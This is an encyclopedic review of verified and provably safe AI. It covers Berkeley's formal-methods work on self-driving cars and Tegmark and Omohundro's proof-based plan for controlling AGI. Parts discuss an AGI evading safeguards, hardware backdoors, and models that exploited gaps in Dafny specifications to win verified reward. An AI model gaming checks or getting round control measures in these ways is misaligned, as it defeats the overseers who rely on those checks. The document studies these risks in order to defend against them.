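# Verified AI and guaranteed safety: Shankar Sastry's agenda and the later proposals for provably safe AI

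## What a safety proof establishes, and Sastry's work on learning controllers

Verified AI is the goal of building artificial intelligence systems with strong assurances, ideally proofs, that they meet mathematically stated requirements. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defined the goal under that name at the University of California, Berkeley, using self-driving cars as the main example. Two later proposals are much broader in scope. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called for using proof as the basis for controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human ability across most intellectual tasks. In 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Seshia, defined "guaranteed safe AI" and named the Berkeley agenda as a central example of it.

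Shankar Sastry came to the subject from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems by feedback. *S. Shankar Sastry*, a profile from CITRIS, the University of California research centre he once directed, lists nonlinear and adaptive control, robotic surgery and autonomous vehicles among his fields. His earlier work on controllers that learn shows on a small scale what a safety proof can establish and what it must assume.

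### Three inputs and an answer

Formal verification means checking, by mathematical proof or algorithmic search, whether a model of a system meets a precise requirement in a model of its surroundings. Seshia and colleagues described it as having three inputs: S, a model of the system; E, a model of its environment; and Φ (phi), the specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. For a self-driving car, S might describe the vehicle and its control software, E the road and everyone else on it, and Φ the requirement that the moving car keep a minimum distance from every other object. A program called a verifier takes all three and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it normally also produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ. If the answer is yes, some verifiers also produce a certificate, a proof record that a small,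 trusted program can check without repeating the search.

A proof covers every case that the models allow, not only the cases that somebody tested. Engineers seldom know E exactly, so they usually over-approximate it by writing a model that allows every behaviour that can occur and, as a rule, some that cannot. If Φ holds across this larger set of behaviours, it also holds across the real ones. But over-approximation also produces false alarms. A traffic model loose enough to contain everything other drivers could conceivably do will also contain crashes that no controller could avoid, and the verifier will report those as failures.

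The method has worked on conventional software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) gave a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification describes, to their knowledge the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program itself.

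The US defence research agency DARPA applied the approach to vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that professional penetration testers spent six weeks attacking an ordinary quadcopter and took control of it in flight. Researchers then rebuilt its software, writing about 80,000 lines of it to a high-assurance standard. They proved, among other things, that the new software is free of memory errors and drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The testers spent another six weeks attacking the rebuilt system, this time with the full source code, and found no way in.

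Both results come with a list of exclusions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct behaviour of the hardware and of any device that writes to memory directly. It adds that even with a proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". HACMS left out hardware faults and attackers with physical access. Its researchers proved that the quadcopter eventually acts on every valid command that reaches it, but the proof does not cover radio jamming, which can stop commands from arriving.

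A proof holds for the models, and it applies to the real world only as far as the models are accurate. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave the general form of such a theorem, which is that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can therefore still go wrong if the assumptions are false or the requirements leave out what people wanted. Their example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. They also explained that AI is harder to verify because programmers can define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed and known machine, while a robot works in surroundings that its designers know only in part.

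### Learning-based model predictive control

Learning from data is the obvious way to cope with surroundings that nobody can describe in advance, but it is hard to reconcile with proof. Statistical estimates converge on the truth with high probability, which is weaker than a guarantee that a limit will always hold. Aswani, Gonzalez, Sastry and Claire Tomlin combined learning with proof in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) by keeping the learned part out of the safety argument.

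Model predictive control is a standard technique. At each time step the controller uses a model to predict where various sequences of inputs would take the system over the next several steps. It picks the cheapest sequence that respects the limits, applies only the first input, and then plans afresh from the new state. Aswani and colleagues wrote the true behaviour of the system as

x(n+1) = A·x(n) + B·u(n) + g(x(n), u(n)),

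where x is the state (a position or a temperature, say), u is the input, A and B are known matrices, and g is everything that this simple linear description leaves out. They assumed that g always stays inside a known bounded set W.

Their controller uses two models. The simple model keeps A and B and lets the error take any value in W, which is over-approximation in the sense above. The learned model replaces g with an estimate that is updated as data come in. Aswani and colleagues called this estimate the oracle, and it can be almost any statistical tool, including a neural network. The controller uses the learned model to predict how well each candidate sequence of inputs would perform, but uses only the simple model to decide whether the sequence is allowed.

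To pass, the state that the simple model predicts i steps ahead must lie inside the permitted region after the controller has shrunk that region by a margin R(i). The margin is the total error that could build up by then:

R(i) = W ⊕ (A+BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A+BK)^(i−1)W.

Here ⊕ adds sets, and K is a feedback rule that damps errors as they arise. The plan must also end in a set from which K can hold the system within its limits indefinitely, whatever errors in W occur.

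The main theorem is that if a permitted plan exists now, then after the controller applies the plan's first input, the real state is within the limits and a permitted plan exists again. To prove it, Aswani and colleagues took the old plan, dropped its first step and added the feedback rule at the end. The error in the step just taken pushes this shifted plan off course, but by no more than the margins allow for, so the plan is still permitted. Repeating the argument shows that the system stays safe at every later time, whatever the oracle returns. The theorem requires a permitted plan at the start, a final set that engineers can compute (for some systems it is empty), and a true error that stays inside W.

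For example, suppose a car must keep at least 2 m from an obstacle, and the simple model's prediction of the gap is wrong by at most 0.3 m over one time step. The controller therefore accepts only inputs for which the simple model predicts a gap of at least 2.3 m. After a week on dry asphalt, the learned model might estimate the error at 0.05 m and give the highest rank to a plan for which the simple model predicts a gap of 2.1 m. The controller would still reject that plan because the gap is below 2.3 m. The learned model can only help choose among plans that meet this limit, for example by finding the one with the smoothest braking.

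Now suppose the road ices over and the true error reaches 0.5 m. A predicted gap of 2.3 m can turn out to be 1.8 m, which violates the specification. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the gap stays at or above 2 m *if* the error stays within 0.3 m. That condition is false on ice, so the proof no longer applies to this car. The engineers could have assumed an error of 0.5 m from the start and planned for a gap of 2.5 m, but the car would then keep a larger gap than it needs on dry roads. If the assumed error is large enough, the controller may have no permitted plan left.

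Aswani and colleagues tried the method on real equipment. In a single room on the Berkeley campus, it cut the energy used for heating and cooling by up to 30% on warm days and up to 70% on cooler ones, compared with the existing thermostat control. A variant in a seven-floor building saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. Those trials showed gains in performance, while the trial relevant to safety used a quadrotor helicopter. The researchers deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable, so that it learned the wrong dynamics, and the controller still kept the aircraft from crashing into the ground. This is good evidence that safety does not depend on the learned model, but it does not show what happens when W itself is wrong.

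The controller needs a specific set W, so a lot depends on where W comes from. Aswani and colleagues thought the assumption unrestrictive because a continuous error over a bounded range always has some bound, but this does not identify the bound. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, they derived W from the compressor's true equations and added a safety margin that they described as subjectively chosen. When there are no true equations to consult, they suggested using the errors left over from fitting the model to data. Driving on a road is such a case, and data from summer driving would not include the errors that ice causes.

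Later researchers have kept the separation but changed the design. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, put the safety check after the learning. Any learned controller may propose an input, and the scheme changes it as little as necessary to keep a safe path available. This proof also assumes a model with bounded uncertainty. Control engineers still cite the 2011 method, for example in *Planning to Learn* (2026), which covers real-time robust adaptive control.

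### People in the environment model

Between 2014 and 2016, Sastry and his colleagues moved on from heating in buildings to systems that share control, or the road, with people, whose behavior is harder to predict because they can change their minds.

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, a 2014 paper by Li, Sadigh and colleagues, considers cars that mostly drive themselves and hand over to the driver when necessary. They wrote the specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually, and used a tool that tries to build a controller that satisfies it. Often no such controller exists, because the environment model allows other traffic to make the car violate the specification. In their example, a car must keep the car ahead in view, but a third car can cut in and block its view and its path.

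When that happens, the tool can produce a counterstrategy, a graph of the moves by which the environment can force a failure. The algorithm searches for the set of moves to delete that blocks every route from the start to a failure with the lowest total penalty, which reflects both the chance of failure and the time the driver would spend in control. Each deleted move becomes an assumption that other traffic will not make that move. While the assumptions hold, the automatic controller provably meets the specification. A monitor checks them during the drive, and if one fails, it alerts the driver at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time.

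Li and colleagues treated the driver as an arbitrary controller, so their proof guarantees a timely warning but nothing about the driving that follows.

Saying more than that requires a model of the driver. Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, again with Sastry, built one the same year in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*. Volunteers drove four courses in a simulator while a camera tracked their posture and a phone application interrupted them with calls and texts. The researchers grouped the recordings by the road ahead and the driver's pose, and used each group to predict the next 1.2 seconds of steering. They used the share of predicted paths that kept the lane, changed lane or left the road to estimate the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next.

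Sadigh and colleagues turned each estimated probability into a range. Under their simplest rule, at 95% confidence, an estimate of 0.20 becomes a range from 0.19 to 0.21. The verifier then computed the worst case over all values in the ranges, such as the highest probability that a distracted driver reaches an unsafe state. Models without ranges gave significantly lower figures for that danger, which Sadigh and colleagues thought might be too optimistic, while the simple ranges risked being too cautious. A third method, based on statistical likelihood, gave figures in between. The result is a bound on a probability that allows for the error of estimating from limited data, but not for people driving differently in a real car than in a simulator.

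That model also describes a person whose surroundings do not react. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead modelled the human as a planner pursuing a goal, inferred the goal from observed driving, and let the autonomous car take the person's likely response into account. The car merges in front of people to slow them down, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that they go first, and a user study suggested that it can influence people in these ways. This makes verification harder because the behaviour of E now depends on what S does, so a driver model that was accurate around one controller may be wrong around the next.

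Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, including Sastry, stated in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) that provably safe systems with humans in the loop require models of human behaviour that are both accurate and precise. These requirements conflict because a model broad enough to include whatever a driver might do leaves the car almost nowhere safe to go, while a car using a narrow model will eventually meet a driver whose behaviour the model excludes. Seshia and colleagues had already listed the difficulty of modelling the environment, including people, as the first challenge in the first version of the verified-AI agenda, dated 1 July 2016.

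## The verified-AI agenda, 2016 to 2022

The agenda went through three versions in six years, and its definition of the goal became weaker. In July 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wanted AI systems "proven to satisfy desired properties". In the October 2017 revision, Seshia and colleagues asked instead for "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness", although their abstract still described systems that are "provably correct". They kept the weaker wording in the longer 2022 version.

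They also used the term "formal methods" broadly. In 2017 they counted simulation as formal verification if it checked simulated runs against a formal specification, even though such methods rely on "best-effort heuristics" to find violations. By 2022 they included any technique that uses some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis. A project can therefore belong to verified AI without proving anything about its system, as is the case with the group's two best-documented experiments of 2020.

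### An emergency brake with a neural network

The main example in the 2022 version is a car with an automatic emergency brake. A camera sends images to a deep neural network, a program whose millions of numerical parameters are set by training on examples. The network detects and classifies whatever is in front of the car, a controller decides whether to brake, and the car's response changes the camera's next images. The researchers used this loop to explain five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the learned component, building verifiers that can handle the whole system, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

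The specification is a problem because nobody can say in mathematical terms what the network should do. A proof that it recognises pedestrians would need a definition of "pedestrian" that covers people in wheelchairs, people pushing bicycles and people half hidden behind a van. The researchers thought such a definition would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write. Labelled photographs are a poor substitute because they give the right answer only for the images in the collection.

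Seshia and colleagues proposed to specify the behaviour of the whole car instead. The requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down and does not refer to the neural network. Engineers can then work backwards from this system-level specification to find which of the network's errors matter. At city speeds, overlooking a stopped lorry 150 m ahead does little harm if the network detects it at 100 m, but if the network still overlooks it at 15 m, the car will probably hit it.

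This is a real advance, but although the specification is precise, only in a simulator can anyone be sure of evaluating it correctly. A simulator records where every object is, so the distance can be measured exactly. A car on the road has to measure it with its own sensors, and if the network misses a pedestrian, the car has no distance to that pedestrian to check.

The environment is also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues wrote that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need, let alone every behaviour. Assuming the worst about everything does not solve the problem, because such models produce false alarms. The researchers recommended using probabilities where data support them and worst-case assumptions elsewhere.

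For whatever remains unknown, they proposed that an algorithm analyse the car and its controller and look for a set of assumptions, A, under which the car meets Φ. For the emergency brake, A might include a minimum road friction and a maximum speed at which other objects approach. A run-time monitor then checks A during the drive and triggers a fallback if A no longer holds. The driver-warning system of 2014, which Sastry also worked on, was an early example of this approach.

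Ideally A would be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee covers the widest range of conditions. But the weakest assumptions may involve things the car cannot sense, such as ice under fresh snow. Engineers may then have to use a stronger assumption that the car can check, for example that the air temperature is well above freezing, and accept that the fallback will sometimes trigger on a dry road. Even in 2022 the researchers reported success only in simple cases. The analysis also cannot produce an assumption about a variable that is missing from the model, and no monitor can remove this limit.

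### What a verifier can do with the network

The learned component is hard to analyse because it has a vast number of possible inputs and many parameters. In the 2022 example, each camera image has 1,000 by 600 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 1.8 million numbers that can each take 256 values. The number of possible images has more than four million digits. The researchers' networks had up to 60 million parameters.

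They suggested two ways to make this manageable. One is abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler model that is easier to analyse. For the brake, an engineer could simulate each situation once with a detector that is always right and once with a detector that is always wrong. If the car is safe in both runs, the network's answer doesn't affect safety in that situation, so the engineer can concentrate on the others. The second way is to search over meaningful features of the scene, such as the positions of cars, their colours and the time of day, and use a graphics program to turn each combination into an image. This search space is far smaller, and a failure found in it could plausibly happen on a road, whereas an image with a few deliberately altered pixels may never occur.

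Neither method removes a more basic obstacle. Seshia and colleagues concluded that verifying AI-based systems is likely to be undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every instance in a finite time. They pointed out that it is already undecidable whether a linear hybrid system ever reaches a given state. Such systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as the switch from cruising to braking. If so, particular AI-based systems may still have proofs, but no verifier can work for all of them. Researchers can either limit verification to tractable classes of systems or accept methods that may give no answer or miss a violation.

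Falsification, a guided search for violations, belongs to the second option. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, showed how to turn the distance requirement into something that a search algorithm can minimise. The requirement says that at every time up to τ, the distance to the obstacle exceeds δ. The corresponding score for one simulated run is

ρ = the smallest value of (distance − δ) between time 0 and time τ.

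If δ is 2.5 m and the car never comes closer than 4.05 m, then ρ is 1.55. If it comes as close as 1.91 m, ρ is −0.59 and the run violates the specification. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the score shows which safe runs came close to failing, so the algorithm can move towards more dangerous cases. Even if it finds no violations, some may exist.

Proof remains possible for parts of the system. In a compositional proof, each component has a contract that states what it guarantees about its outputs, given certain assumptions about its inputs. For the brake, the perception system might guarantee a distance estimate within a certain error, the controller might guarantee full braking below a certain distance, and the vehicle might guarantee a certain deceleration under full braking. If each contract holds and the three together imply Φ, the car is safe. Perception is again the main difficulty, because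 engineers cannot write a complete contract for a component whose task they cannot define. The researchers therefore proposed inferring partial contracts from an analysis of the whole system.

### A verified backup

The researchers thought the hardest challenge was designing AI systems that are correct by construction, meaning that the design process itself guarantees that the system meets its specification. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues expected this to be "difficult, if not impossible" in many scenarios, including autonomous driving. In 2022 they wrote more generally that for many AI systems there will always be environments without a provable guarantee.

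They therefore wanted to combine proof at design time with protection during operation, and gave the Simplex architecture as an example. In Simplex, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to the backup before it is too late for the backup to keep the system safe.

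The safety argument depends mostly on when the switch happens. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 8 m/s². The braking distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. A half-second delay adds 10 m and the required gap adds 2 m, so the backup must take over at least 37 m before the obstacle. If it does, and the car brakes as hard as assumed, safety does not depend on the complex controller.

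The backup also needs data showing that there is an obstacle 37 m ahead. Sastry's learning-based controller of 2011 also kept the learned part outside the safety argument, but its proof assumed that the system's current state was known. In the emergency brake, a neural network supplies part of that state. Simplex can protect a car from a learned planner's bad decisions but not, by itself, from a learned camera system that misses an obstacle. The researchers acknowledged in 2022 that existing methods for run-time protection either covered specific classes of systems or required engineers to design the monitors and fallbacks by hand.

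### Tests on a track and a runway

The group built two open-source tools to put these ideas into practice. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language for describing scenes, such as one in which a pedestrian starts to cross after a random delay. VerifAI samples scenes from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator, scores each run against the specification and uses the scores to choose further tests.

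In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues asked whether failures found in this way also happen to a real car. They chose a right turn across the path of a pedestrian who stops partway. Their Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waits before crossing, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they stop. The specification required at least 2.5 m between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulations of Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, violated it.

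The researchers then picked seven cases: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay near failures, and two that had passed comfortably. They tested these in 23 runs in total on a closed track in California, using a Lincoln sedan and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. The two failing cases produced unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 runs, including one collision. The other five cases were safe in 14 of 15 runs. Simulation was evidently a good way to choose track tests, though eight runs are too few for a precise failure rate, since 5 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

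Fremont and colleagues also concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car. In one case, the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 m to the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 m in one of the track runs. They also traced the six unsafe runs to their likely causes. In the collision, the perception system lost the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, the car wrongly predicted where the pedestrian would go, and in the remaining four it planned badly, alternating between yielding and overtaking. A verified backup might have helped in those four, because the car had apparently seen the pedestrian.

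In the same year, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) published *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a study with Boeing that covered finding a neural network's failures, explaining them and retraining the network. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steers. The specification required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

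Over more than 4,000 simulated runs with varying weather, time of day and starting position, TaxiNet met the specification in only 55% and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in the early morning, at runway intersections and on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the afternoon problem came from the aircraft's shadow, which moves through the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They then reran the failing cases with the true position instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the specification every time, so the network had caused all of those failures.

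The team retrained the network on new images, with extra ones from the start of the runway and the area around the intersection. The success rate rose to 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in 0.5% of runs. But the new network was worse on the rest of the runway than two others that the team had retrained without this emphasis. In a separate attempt, further training with added pictures of the intersection lowered one network's success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The team could use the system-level specification to find faults and trace them to the network, but not to work out how to train a network without faults.

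### Combining proofs with tests

Members of the group have since returned to the emergency brake. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), including Seshia, presented a tool that combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions into a single bound on the probability that a system meets its specification. The car in their example estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assumed that the manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which relies on machine learning, has no guarantee.

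When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings lie within the permitted error, so the median does too, whatever the camera reads. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so they did not need to test the 35% of conditions in which both guarantees apply and spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of simulated cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%.

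This is the clearest demonstration so far that compositional proof can help with a system that contains a learned component, but the result is modest. A bound of 94.59% leaves room for failure in about one case out of eighteen. The tool adds up the possible failure rates of the components, and Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified at least 99% of the time, so more testing could not have raised the bound above 99%. The case study also contains no actual neural network, because the simulated camera takes the true distance and adds a little random noise. The result holds for the simulator, and the researchers left the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

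Writing the proofs has become a much smaller obstacle. The proofs for the brake took significant time to write by hand, but for a drone of similar complexity, the researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write them in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the tool that wrote it. Faster proof writing does not make the assumptions about sensors and brakes any more accurate, and those assumptions now account for more of the remaining doubt.

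### Driving on open roads

Driverless cars now carry passengers in several American cities. The safety evidence published by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is statistical. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

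An advantage of this kind of evidence over everything in the Berkeley experiments is that it needs no model of the environment, because the cars met real pedestrians, weather and whatever else was on the road. But it gives an average over the roads and conditions the cars happened to meet, and a good average can hide a fault that appears only in one unusual situation.

Such a fault became public in November 2026. A state spokesperson quoted in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) said three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on 5 November. Around the same time, another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police hold back the cars behind them. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department found that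 repeated incursions into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country, Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The department's statement describes what the cars did but not why, so any judgment about whether a run-time monitor could have caught these cases is inference. A monitor that checked only the minimum distance would probably have been too late or of no use. A car can enter a closed lane and keep well clear of every cone, worker and truck in it, and it can overtake a police car at a safe distance. The agenda's standard example of a specification would have allowed both.

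A monitor for the assumption that the lane ahead is open to traffic would have had a better chance. It could look for cones, signs and slow police cars with flashing lights. The 2022 agenda also allows monitors to use sources other than the car's sensors, which could include a road authority's list of planned closures. Closures were not an unknown variable by then, because similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED. But "closed to traffic" is almost as hard to define as "pedestrian", because road crews mark closures in many ways. A monitor that relied on the same neural network as the rest of the car would also miss any cones that the network missed. An independent list of closures would avoid that problem, but only for closures entered in time.

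The monitor would also need a safe action to trigger. On a city street, the car can usually brake and stop, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous when other traffic is moving at full speed. To move to the shoulder, the car has to find a gap and predict what the drivers around it will do. A backup controller for freeways would therefore depend on much of the same perception and prediction that makes the main controller hard to verify.

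## Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably safe systems

The Berkeley agenda treats a car's surroundings, such as an icy road, as unpredictable but not hostile. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted guarantees that hold even when an AI more intelligent than any human, or a person using such an AI, is searching for a way around them. They thought the usual approach, training a neural network until its behaviour fits human preferences, was valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can alter an openly released model and use it maliciously.

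This change of aim also changes what counts as evidence. If a system fails in one case in a million and the cases arise at random, its owner may accept the risk. But an attacker who can choose the case will choose the one that fails. Waymo's crash statistics and the 94.59% bound for the simulated emergency brake are therefore weak evidence of security. Tegmark and Omohundro turned to proof because it covers every case in the model, and because no one, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People would need to trust only the small program that checks a proof, not the AI that produced it.

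### From a learned algorithm to restricted hardware

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of Python, but the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would make the search manageable by splitting proofs into parts. A blind search for a proof of 40 binary symbols must cover about 1.1 trillion strings. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 symbols, the two searches together cover about 2.1 million.

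In their plan, AI would first discover an algorithm, typically by training a neural network. It would then rewrite the algorithm as proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. Finally, a global industry standard would require powerful computers to run only code whose proof has passed this check. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend it to requirements such as an AGI never lying or escaping. Humans would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

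The last step needs new, provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet a formal specification, such as a processor that cannot run code without a valid proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that allows an action, such as a drone's take-off, only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. Meta-contracts would set the rules for creating and changing other contracts, such as requiring a vote. The devices would carry sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys inside.

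The paper's main example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a dangerous virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a check at every stage. The design AI would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans, data centres would run only certified programs, and chip factories would sell only processors with the checks built in. DNA-synthesis machines and drones would also need a proof before operating. One working check could stop the attack, but some checks are more feasible than others. A processor can check a proof about code with existing mathematics, while proving that a biological design is safe for humans requires a formal definition of harm and an adequate model of human biology, which nobody has yet.

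Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal differs most sharply from the Berkeley agenda in that the deployed systems would "generally not be neural networks". Seshia and colleagues kept the network in the car and used system-level specifications to find which of its errors mattered. Tegmark and Omohundro considered the inside of a language model far too messy to verify, so they wanted to discard the network once it had learned something useful. They argued that networks are powerful because of how they learn, with training able to improve their parameters in small steps. They saw no reason why ordinary software could not run the same algorithm just as efficiently after training.

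They suggested two ways to obtain that software. An AI could write down what it knows as code, much as physicists write down the law of gravity. But they feared that only an AGI could do this for all its knowledge, and by then it might be too late. The other way is to have other AI tools extract the algorithm from the trained network, which depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

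Both routes depend on a verifier being able to handle whatever the network has learned. That is plausible for sorting a list, but there may be no short description of how to recognise pedestrians. Rewriting the network as readable code would not solve the Berkeley group's specification problem, because the proof would still need a definition of "pedestrian".

### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They based this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find and a malicious one will use.

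The theorem does not support the first step. It guarantees only that an unprovable property fails in some model of the axioms, and that model need not match the real machine. Suppose the axioms for an electronic lock specify that it opens for the right key, but not what happens with any other key. Nobody can prove that the lock stays shut for a wrong key, because the axioms also fit a lock that opens for every key. The real lock may still stay shut for every wrong key. Engineers can add the missing axiom, but they have to examine the lock to find out whether it is true.

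The argument works better for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description of how each state leads to the next. Tegmark and Omohundro appealed to the finiteness of computers. If no reachable state violates the property, a list of those states is a proof. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A shorter proof may exist, but there is no guarantee that any proof is short enough to find.

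An attacker has the same difficulty. Every password system is vulnerable to a stranger guessing the password, but a good password is so hard to guess that the system is secure in practice. Many proofs in cryptography likewise rest on the unproven assumption that certain calculations are too hard to reverse, as Omohundro acknowledged in 2024.

Attacks on the hardware are a separate problem. A proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, as the proof of the seL4 microkernel does. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. The proof remains valid, but the memory no longer behaves as the proof assumes. Omohundro used Rowhammer to argue that designers need formal models of the electronics too.

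Tegmark and Omohundro also described a backdoor hidden in a chip's circuitry, where a rare instruction charges a tiny capacitor until it opens access. They listed provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems, and ideally wanted proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. Modelling more attacks makes a device harder to break, but the proof covers only the modelled attacks, and a superintelligent adversary is the most likely to think of others.

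The remaining part of the argument, that a guarantee requires a proof, is nearly true by definition and does not show that proofs can provide guarantees about physical machines.

### The forecasts of 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet do what their plan required, but they expected rapid progress, and in mathematics they were right. In 2023 they cited a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath test. In 2025 the Seed-Prover system, working with a geometry engine, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, has written Lean proofs for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for decades, as Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement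 Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised.

Progress on verified programs has been fast but less even. In an early baseline from *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but produced a successful proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt per task. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave models a formal specification and asked for both a program and its proof. The success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Lean requires more explicit proofs than the other two, which leave much of the routine logic to automatic solvers. On the narrower task of verifying programs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

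Scores vary with the tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny. These scores date from February 2026 or earlier, so the best current models probably do better.

Weak specifications are likely to be a more lasting problem. Tan trained models by rewarding them for programs that the Dafny verifier accepted. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, the pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

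Those models learned to exploit gaps by trial and error. A hostile AI could do so deliberately, and all its proofs would be valid. A stronger prover would not help, because the fault is in the statement being proved. Writing the right statement can be slow even in pure mathematics. Tan notes that in one project, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate a key theorem's statement into Lean.

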